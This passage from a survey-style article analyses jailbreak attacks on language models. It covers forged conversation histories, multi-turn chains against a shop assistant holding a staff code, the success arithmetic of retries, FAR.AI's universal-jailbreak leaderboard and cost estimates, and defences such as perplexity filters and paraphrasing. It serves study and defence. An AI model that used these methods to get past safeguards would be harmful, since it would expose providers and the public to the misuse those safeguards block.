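A fixed chain can use invented exchanges as the earlier part of the same conversation, whereas the many-shot prompts described earlier use them as examples of an assistant that answers everything. Meng and colleagues have two versions. In one, the assistant appears to have already started a cooperative answer. In the other, a different task comes between the request and the answer, because they found that a model was more likely to produce harmful text after a delay than immediately after the request. The later *Response Attack* (2025) also places an injected reply before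 its final prompt.

Meng and colleagues tested their attack on ten models. With up to ten queries per request, it succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 82% with GPT-4o. These figures don't measure the success rate of a script that is tried only once, which would presumably be lower.

The attacker must control the assistant's past messages, which normally requires API access, as with many-shot prompts. With an API, the developer's program stores the conversation and can send a history that never took place. In an ordinary chat product, the provider stores the conversation. A customer on the shop's website could claim that the assistant had mentioned a code, but the claim would appear in the customer's own message, and the assistant's real replies would still contradict it.

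Meng and colleagues think this protection is weaker than it looks. They argue that a user who knows how a system marks each speaker could imitate those marks inside an ordinary message, so that the model treats part of the message as its own earlier reply. This would require the product to pass the imitation to the model as if it were genuine. The Mastermind paper by Li and colleagues, however, says that users of standard web chatbots cannot forge past replies, and its own attack uses only the target's real replies.

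## What happens when the target refuses or answers unexpectedly

How a target departs from the script partly determines how much it disrupts the attack. Most of the examples below use the earlier three-message chain against the shop assistant, in which the attacker asks about current promotions, then how staff apply one at the till, then for the code.

### Refusals and blocked messages

The simplest failure occurs when the target refuses a step that later messages depend on. Suppose the assistant names a promotion but declines to discuss how staff use the till. The attacker's last message then asks for a code that the assistant never mentioned, on a subject the assistant has just declined to discuss. That request could still work, whereas the last message of the two-halves chain fails without both earlier answers.

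A provider's filter can also disrupt the script. If it blocks the question about the till before the model sees it, the attacker gets a standard notice and the script continues without that question or its answer. If the provider closes the chat, the attacker cannot send the remaining messages. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted blocks by providers' classifiers separately from the models' refusals, because nothing said in the conversation could change those blocks.

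### Replies that do not fit the script

A target can also disrupt a chain without refusing. An assistant that has only mentioned deliveries may respond to a follow-up about "that promotion" by pointing out the mistake, asking which promotion the customer means, or guessing. A guess can mislead the attacker, because an assistant that invents a promotion may also invent a code for it.

The loss can also build up gradually. *Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) describes an attack in which each prompt asks the target to rework its previous reply, so anything missing from one reply is missing from the next. The attack program normally checks for such gaps. With the check switched off, the average length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies fell from 342 tokens to 99.

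The target's answers can also drift to a harmless topic, even though a fixed script stays on its subject. For example, the assistant might respond to the question about the till with a general account of how shops use discount codes. When the attacker then asks for the code, the assistant gives the public one from the shop's newsletter.

A scripted chain of questions can drift from the attacker's goal even before the target replies. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, write chains from predicted replies, as in ActorAttack, but require the last predicted reply to meet the attacker's goal. Otherwise the chain might end with a question about the law on the subject, which the target could answer fully without giving the attacker anything useful.

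A reply can also sound compliant without providing what was asked for. The assistant might say it is happy to help with the code, then explain where on a receipt the code would appear. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that such replies are common. They scored several attacks on six models from 2024 with two judges. One checked for refusal phrases. The other, a GPT model, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm and detail, and only a 5 counted as a success.

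| Attack | No refusal phrase | Rated 5 by the GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 27.0% | 6.2% |
| ActorAttack | 90.2% | 66.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.3% | 10.3% |
| Crescendo | 96.7% | 8.9% |

In one Crescendo conversation, the attacker wanted to know how a minor could illegally buy a handgun, and the target described the penalties instead. The phrase list counted this as a success. Some replies in the gap between the columns may have been partly harmful, with scores of 3 or 4. Tang and colleagues ran these attacks to compare them with their own, and used a small model as the attacker, so the low figures may understate what the attacks can do.

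A classifier that looks for harmful text can make a similar mistake. Wu and colleagues show a case where the attacker wanted a fake news story and got an inflammatory text that was not a news story. Llama Guard flagged the text as unsafe, so the attack would count as a success if nobody checked the text against the original request.

### Safe partial answers

The assistant might explain that staff enter a code at the till, say that it cannot share the code, and offer to list the public promotions. This tells the attacker more than a refusal would, but less than they need. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer this way with a method called safe-completion training.

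*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI changed its approach to refusals. Earlier models learned to judge a request and then either comply or refuse, so the result depended heavily on how the user's intent came across. In the paper's example, two prompts ask for the same technical information about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. A jailbreak template exploits the same weakness when its framing makes a request look innocent.

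Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It has two main stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject and produces an answer. OpenAI filters out unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest, without showing it the policy. The model learns to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
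- general guidance without operational detail, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- a polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if it cannot safely help even in part

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training reinforces the ones that score well. The score is

r = h × s

where s measures safety and h measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A severe policy violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative.

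With made-up numbers for the shop example, revealing the code scores 0 because s = 0. A bare refusal is safe but barely helpful, so it might score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Explaining how codes work and offering the public promotions might score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the partial answer over both replies the attacker prepared for.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training. Safe-completion training made the model safer when the intent was unclear and left it about as safe on malicious prompts. Its safe replies to malicious prompts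 were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. A reasoning model graded the replies, but human reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model overall on a sample of 2,000 prompts.

Others besides OpenAI are moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. When Jordan had models refuse a deliberately excessive request, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ended by offering something else 90.1% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 66.2% of the time.

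The tests of safe-completion training used ordinary ChatGPT prompts, not scripted attacks, so its effect on a fixed chain is an inference. Even a chain that resends a step after a refusal handles partial answers badly. If the program does not treat the partial answer as a refusal, it sends the next message, which relies on a detail the target left out. If it does, it repeats the question and may get the same general answer. A person reading the reply could use the information in it or take up any offer the target made.

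Partial answers may still help the attacker in the early steps, which usually ask for background. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had sometimes refused and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four tries. A chain might therefore get further against a model that gives partial answers, but still fail at the step that requests the detail the attacker wants. In the shop example, the assistant would explain why staff codes exist but still keep the code secret.

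### Refusals that stay in the history

The model rereads the conversation at every turn, so refusing to discuss staff procedures could make it more likely to refuse the request for the code. This may be because the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, or because the first refusal marks the subject as sensitive.

Wu and colleagues tested how earlier turns affect refusal by changing the conversation history. They wrote three-turn conversations for ten harmful requests and compared harmless earlier turns, earlier turns containing a suspicious word such as "bomb", and a history with standard refusals added. The added refusals raised the estimated chance of another refusal the most. But the sample was small, and the estimate was only the probability that the final reply would begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", though a cooperative answer can also begin that way.

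*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference. An attacker model held five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages, writing each new message after reading the earlier ones. The attack succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.64% of those where the first reply was a refusal. About 29% of conversations began with a refusal, so the success rate in the rest must have been around 74%.

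Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal staying in the context. That may be part of it, but there are two other reasons to expect a gap:

- The prompts that drew a first refusal were probably harder cases. In a public set of direct harmful questions, 49% met a refusal on the first turn, compared with 12% of prompts written by the researchers' own testers.
- A conversation counted as a success if any of its five replies was unsafe. In English, 23.6% succeeded on the first turn, and nearly all of these fall in the group without a first refusal by definition.

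An attacker who could erase the refusal would therefore not necessarily get back to 74%.

Jordan's experiment uses newer models and better controls, but a different kind of request. It tests the door-in-the-face technique, a sales tactic in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. The main test used 60 questions asking for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserves a particular accusation. In August 2026, Jordan put each question to nine models ten times under each of several conditions. The table shows how often four of the models answered.

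| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question it answered | After it refused a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Compared with asking directly, a refusal in the history raised compliance on Opus 5 and lowered it on the other three. But a harmless question and answer also lowered compliance on all nine models. A chain always has earlier turns, so it is more relevant to compare a refused turn with an answered one, and compliance was no lower after a refused turn on any model. This was partly because the smaller request came across as a concession. When the refused request was on an unrelated subject, compliance was significantly lower than with a direct question on five models, by 12 points or more, and higher on Opus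 5 and Opus 4.5.

The results may not carry over to requests for forbidden information. Jordan also tried six of the models on requests from public test sets that the models refused only some of the time. None became significantly more likely to answer after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's answer rate fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests were for something usable, like instructions or code. Jordan suggests that a model that has refused to provide something also refuses a smaller amount of it, but may still give an opinion or explanation that the refusal did not cover. If so, a refusal to discuss the till would hinder the shop attack less than a refusal to reveal any part of the code.

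Other experiments do not settle the question. Tang and colleagues removed exchanges that the target kept refusing, and also removed safety warnings from its other answers. On 50 requests, this produced two to seven more successes on five models and one fewer on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but either change could be responsible. One version of the attack in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) keeps rejected exchanges in the history, but an evaluator's score determines which exchanges are rejected, so a rejected answer need not have been a refusal. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that compliance depends on the course of the conversation as well as its content, which is a broader claim than one about refusals.

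None of these studies isolates the effect of a genuine refusal on the next message of a fixed chain. That would require running the same chain many times, stopping at a refusal, and continuing from two copies of the conversation, one with the refusal and one with a neutral reply of similar length. The studies also don't measure how often a fixed chain ends at an intermediate refusal. First-turn refusal rates in Singhania and colleagues' data range from 4% to 65% depending on the model and prompt set, so a single figure for all chains would not mean much.

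### The arithmetic of a chain

Even without that figure, some simple arithmetic shows how quickly small risks add up. Let pᵢ be the probability that step i gets the reply the chain needs, given that all the earlier steps did. If every one of n steps is needed, the chain succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each step in a five-step chain has a 0.9 probability of success, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the probability for one step falls to 0.5, the chain succeeds only 33% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.5). When all five steps are equally likely to succeed, the chain fails more often than not once each step's probability drops below about 0.87. Li and colleagues' claim that fixed chains typically break could therefore be true even of chains whose individual steps usually work.

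Now let the attacker retry the weak step up to k times. If p is the chance of success on the first attempt and r is the chance on each retry, the step eventually succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and three retries, the results are:

| Case | Weak step succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 50% | 33% |
| Three retries, r = 0.5 | 94% | 62% |
| Three retries, r = 0.1 | 64% | 42% |

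If the attempts are independent, r stays at 0.5 and retrying raises the weak step's success rate to 94%, so the chain does slightly better than one whose five steps each succeed 90% of the time. If a refusal makes each later attempt much less likely to succeed, most of the benefit of retrying disappears.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and r could be low for two reasons. The refusal in the history might make the model more likely to refuse again, or the refused requests might be ones it would nearly always refuse. The arithmetic is the same either way, but removing the refusal from the history would help only in the first case.

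These figures also assume that later steps return to a success rate of 0.9 after a successful retry, even with up to three refusals in the conversation, which favors the attacker. But treating every request alike can underestimate the attacker's success. Suppose nine requests in ten pass every step and the tenth fails every step. Each step then works for 90% of requests, and so does the whole chain, because the same requests pass each time. Calculating P therefore requires each step's success rate among conversations that have reached that step, not an average across all requests.

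An attacker can also rerun the whole chain in a new conversation, which removes the earlier refusals from the context and does not require reading the intermediate replies. Three independent runs of a chain that works 33% of the time would succeed at least once 70% of the time, but would take up to 15 messages, compared with eight for one run with three retries. The runs are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a request that the model tends to refuse will be difficult in every run.

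The result changes again if the weak step is optional. Suppose the second of the five steps works half the time, and the attacker can do without it. If missing it costs nothing, only the other four steps matter and the chain succeeds 66% of the time. If missing it lowers the last step from 0.9 to 0.6, the figure is 55%:

0.9³ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.55

An optional step can also do harm if the model refuses it. Suppose the refusal stays in the history and lowers each of the three remaining steps from 0.9 to 0.7. The chain then succeeds 48% of the time:

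0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.7³) = 0.48

The attacker would do better to leave the step out and keep the 66%, unless a good answer makes the later steps more likely to work. In the shop example, the question about the till gives the assistant a reason to mention a code, but also an early chance to refuse.

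## How public templates fare against current models

Most of the success rates given so far are for models that providers have since replaced. The best evidence on newer models comes from the *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026. The researchers ran 1,500 pre-written attacks against each of four leading models and counted the universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on at least three quarters of the forbidden requests in a domain such as explosives or hacking. They found 448 on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

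### How FAR.AI built the attacks

Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities where people share jailbreaks. Twenty-three contain the forbidden request and could work alone. Another 21 add something around the request, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The last six are follow-up messages the attacker sends after the first reply, whatever that reply was. Against the shop assistant, an attack might combine the staff training exercise, which contains the request for the code, with an invented job title for the assistant and a stock follow-up asking for more detail.

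The researchers rarely copied a public prompt word for word. They expected exact copies to do worse because providers patch widely circulated prompts, so they took the idea behind each one and wrote a new version that would fit any request. The leaderboard therefore measures whether the published ideas still work in new wording, rather than how well templates pasted from a website work. That is the more important question if rewording is as easy as Shen and colleagues found in 2023.

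The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations for the random pool without regard to what usually works. One experienced tester specified 500 by hand for the expert pool, choosing which additions, encodings and follow-ups to pair with each of the 23 core techniques.

All 1,500 attacks are context-free. Each attack sends most of its content in one message, and the optional follow-up makes it at most a short fixed chain. Timm and colleagues call such attacks static and exclude dynamic ones, which repeatedly query the target and change the attack based on the results. This distinction differs slightly from the one between context-free and context-aware attacks. A suffix made with GCG is context-free in use, but they exclude it because finding it takes an iterative search. By the same rule, they would exclude a template evolved by GPTFuzzer.

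The test excludes dynamic methods because an iterative search is affordable for a few prompts but too expensive for 1,500 attacks on hundreds of requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, likewise said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

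### Requests, judges and stages

The test used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half were simpler questions with an obviously harmful aim. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a template and counted it as answered if any reply succeeded. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. Because the models answered so few requests without templates, the effect of adding them is much easier to see than in Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5.

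Three automated judges score each reply from 0 to 1. One rates how fully it complies, another how relevant it is to the request, and the third how many of the harmful details on a prepared list it contains. An attack succeeds if the reply scores at least 0.75 with the first two judges and at least 0.5 with the third. A reply that sounds willing but gives only general information should fall short on the third score.

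Members of the FAR.AI team also labelled 600 replies from earlier Claude and Grok models by hand. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros, though, because the reviewers found no successful attacks in a random sample of 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

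Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages and judged each domain separately.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share the attack must succeed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

The first stage is small but lenient. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail it only about 3% of the time, so the stage probably screened out few universal jailbreaks.

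### What the attacks achieved

| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The expert wrote one set of attacks for all the models without tuning it to any of them, so these results reflect general experience with jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found that the expert concentrated on a few techniques that raise the success rate, while many techniques in the random pool had no effect or lowered it. Both pools did best in the same domains on the same models, which suggests that the expert exploited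 known weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

The totals overstate how much the attacks vary. Each of the 448 attacks is built on one of 23 core techniques, and many share the same additions, although FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes them as distinct. A provider might be able to stop dozens of them with one fix.

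Biology was an exception, with the random pool producing no universal jailbreak on any model. The expert pool produced none on Grok 4.5 either, although it had found ten on the older Grok 4.3. Providers' filters may partly explain this. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a template, filters on Grok and Gemini blocked more than 80% of them before the model wrote anything, but none of the requests about explosives. Such filters can't fully explain robustness, though, because those on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked hardly any of the chemical requests, and no attack was universal for those requests either.

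Newer models were not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every domain except biology. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came before the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

Even with a count of zero, some attacks may work on a few requests without reaching 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one cyber request with no template. Universal jailbreaks may also exist but be rare. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the possible combinations are universal. There are over 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still be universal.

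### What the cost figures mean

The leaderboard also estimates what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues imagine someone who takes attacks from the random pool one at a time, tries each on a few requests, and pays for a full test only if it does well. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query, 8 is the number of queries in the quick test, and 103 is the number needed to be confident that an attack is universal. The share of attacks that pass the quick test is s. N is the number of attacks in the pool and W is roughly how many of them would pass both tests, so the attacker has to go through N / W attacks. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

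With made-up numbers, suppose a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of the attacks pass the quick test, 20 attacks in 1,000 are universal, and R is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 queries on average, which costs 35 cents. The attacker goes through 50 attacks for $17.50, and the correction doubles that to $35.

With this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. An attacker who skips the quick test pays much more, up to $954 on Grok and about $6,200 on Gemini. The models stayed in the same order when the researchers varied the other settings.

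FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives different figures: $58 for Grok and $24 for Grok's cyber domain alone. The more careful method puts that domain at $206, the highest of the four that broke. The post's figures appear to be simple averages, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Many successes lower such an average, even if most of them are variations on one idea. The post also claims that the $58 attack drew harmful information from every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, since the $58 is for an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no such attack in biology.

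The report gives a minimum cost of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The minimum is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It depends on how many attacks the researchers tried, so it would rise if they tried more and failed again, and it can't be used to tell which of the two strongest models is harder to break. It is 69 to 139 times the more careful estimates for Grok.

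These figures cover the cost of queries for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, but not the work of building it, so they are not market prices. Timm and colleagues suggest using them to compare models, since an attacker without the toolkit would face different costs.

### Universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol

Some reusable attacks have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with OpenAI over several rounds before the model's release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some worked through long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as looking for software vulnerabilities.

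The two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | week of 13 July 2026, after release | before release on 9 July 2026 |
| What the testers could see | the replies, as an ordinary API customer would | the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live labels from the classifiers |
| Search | 1,500 attacks fixed in advance | repeated rounds, with OpenAI changing its defences in between |
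| Domains with universal jailbreaks | none of five | cyber |

Unlike an outside attacker, UK AISI's testers could see each classifier's output and the monitor's reasons for flagging an attack, so they could change the part that was getting it caught. They also tested earlier versions of the defences. By the time of the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, and FAR.AI ran its tests after that. The published results don't show how much of the difference comes from access, skill, timing or the choice of tasks.

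Sources also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of a list of questions, each answered in text. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies uses the word for attacks that let someone carry out a harmful process needing many interactions with a model. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Like a GPTFuzzer template, such an attack may well be context-free once finished. The results are therefore compatible. Templates assembled from public ideas failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, but skilled testers with inside information could still produce reusable attacks.

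OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the blocking systems switched off, 10.0% with them on, and none after OpenAI strengthened its defences against the attack. This shows that a provider can shut down a particular reusable attack once it has a copy, but it is weaker evidence that the provider can stop new ones. UK AISI expects further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to those it has already found.

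### Evolved single-prompt templates

An earlier experiment also found a wide gap between models. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) tried to automatically improve the three formats that Ha and colleagues had used to convert a conversation into one prompt. A language model proposed new formats based on the existing ones' scores. The program checked that each proposal had slots for the attacker's messages, tested it on GPT-4.1, and kept the best for the next round.

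A second copy of GPT-4.1 judged the replies on a scale from 0 to 1. In preliminary runs, a score of 0.25 counted as a success, and the original formats succeeded so often that there was little pressure to improve. Kim and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 0.70. The search then ran for five rounds and produced two new formats, with an overall success rate of 44.8% (103 of 230 attempts).

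The evolved formats were not clearly better than the handmade originals. They succeeded 47.5% and 37.5% of the time, compared with 52%, 52% and 34% for the three originals, and each figure comes from only 40 or 50 attempts. The last round had the lowest success rate of the five.

Kim and colleagues then tried all five formats on five models, with 100 prompts for each combination.

| Model | Average success rate |
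|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The 64.4% for GPT-4.1 can't be compared with the earlier 44.8% because the two runs used different samples of prompts. In this table, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of format. Averaged over the five models, the best format succeeded 36.6% of the time and the worst 33.2%. An attacker might therefore gain more by switching to a weaker model than by spending half a year refining the format, manually or automatically. Such switching is also FAR.AI's main worry about uneven safeguards.

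The zeros come from 500 attempts on each model, and Kim and colleagues point out that they don't prove immunity. Resisting five closely related templates is also weak evidence about resistance to others. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted all five formats in 2025, and a year later FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't necessarily mean Google's safeguards got worse, because FAR.AI used different requests and judges and a much wider range of techniques.

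### Whether the answers are any use

Judges that only check for refusal phrases count vague or useless replies as successes. StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Kim and colleagues adapted for their judge, was a response to these "empty" jailbreaks. It measures how specific and convincing a reply is as well as whether the model refused. Their judge still tended to give longer replies higher scores, which may partly reward wordiness. When attacks on GPT-4.1 failed, it was usually because the model refused outright or gave information that nobody could act on.

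A jailbreak might also make the model less competent, for instance because it has to answer in an odd format. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a loss, along with 2026 research indicating that it disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's test also found almost no loss. When nothing was blocking the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. UK AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks.

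These results are for cyber tasks, where a program can check whether the answer works. FAR.AI's judges checked that replies were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so some of its universal jailbreaks may produce detailed instructions that would fail in practice. Timm and colleagues doubt this would change the comparison between models, because the gap is so large. They plan to add tests of the models' capabilities to later versions.

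### Newer models and sustained pressure

The leaderboard's first results date from July 2026, and the developers have since released newer models. In December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for models including Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon.

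Most of those results are about other risks. The closest to a jailbreak is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, again a large gap between models. These figures don't show how either model would respond to a jailbreak template from its own user.

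The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. iAfrica gives no figures and doesn't explain whether the pressure came from more attempts, which a stock of templates would allow, or from longer conversations.

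## What simple defences do to pre-written attacks

A provider can stop some jailbreaks without retraining its model by checking or changing the model's input and output. Pre-written attacks are easy to stop this way because their wording is fixed, and the attacker won't adjust it when the provider's software interferes. Researchers proposed several such defences in 2023 and 2024, most of which need little enough computation to run on every message. The original tests used models that providers have since replaced, so the success rates are out of date, but the tests still show which attacks each defence can stop.

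### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. The filter runs the user's prompt through a language model, often a small, old one such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. The filter passes prompts with a perplexity below a chosen threshold to the target model and blocks the rest, usually with a standard refusal.

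Suppose someone asks the shop assistant for the staff discount code in 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10. An attacker then adds an optimized suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises from 10 to about 750:

10^((12 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 32) ≈ 750

Whether the filter blocks this prompt depends on the threshold, and researchers have chosen very different ones. *ArtPrompt* (2024) uses 175.57, the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests in its test set. That threshold would block the prompt, but the 1,000 used in *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) would let it through.

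A natural-language template would pass either filter. If the attacker wraps the request in a 500-token story about a staff training exercise, and the story's tokens also have a probability of about 1 in 10, the perplexity stays at 10. Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not what the writer intends. The search that produces a suffix doesn't favour tokens that follow naturally from the last, whereas a person writing a story chooses such words without trying.

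Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter against GCG suffixes on five small open models. Without the filter, the attack succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, 70% to Falcon, 96% to Guanaco, and 4% and 12% to the other two. The filter let at most 1% of the attack prompts through to each model.

The filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions from a public test set. A second version, which checks the prompt in chunks of ten tokens, flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues round this to one in ten and call it untenable for a filter that discards what it flags. They suggest sending suspicious prompts to a further check instead. By contrast, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a low rate of false alarms as a particular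 advantage of perplexity filters, because ordinary users rarely write improbable text. The rate presumably depends on the threshold and on how many users send code, lists or other unusual text.

Checking perplexity in chunks matters when the suffix comes after a long prompt. The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected average 555 tokens. If the 20-token suffix follows that many ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 13, but a ten-token chunk inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 10,000.

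Jain and colleagues also tested the filter against an attacker who knew about it and searched for suffixes with low perplexity. These suffixes could nearly always get past the basic version, but only 20% got past the version that checks chunks, and by that point they worked hardly better than the request with no suffix. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did somewhat better. The filter is therefore hard to beat with a suffix, but attackers can get around it by writing in ordinary language. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) found that the perplexity of its attack prompts overlapped with that of harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to stop them would block ordinary users too. *MemPoison* (2026) reports the same problem with text that an attacker plants in an AI agent's memory.

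### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence uses a second language model to rewrite each prompt, and only the new version goes to the target. The defence relies on a suffix working only as an exact string. The rewrite is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, and since the suffix has none, the rewriting model usually omits it.

Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the rewriting. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

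| Target | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all the requests even without an attack. Alpaca's rate dropped slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca received that refusal instead.

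Having GPT-3.5 reword instructions lowered the quality of answers to harmless ones by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. Occasionally GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna replied to that answer by thanking the user for the information.

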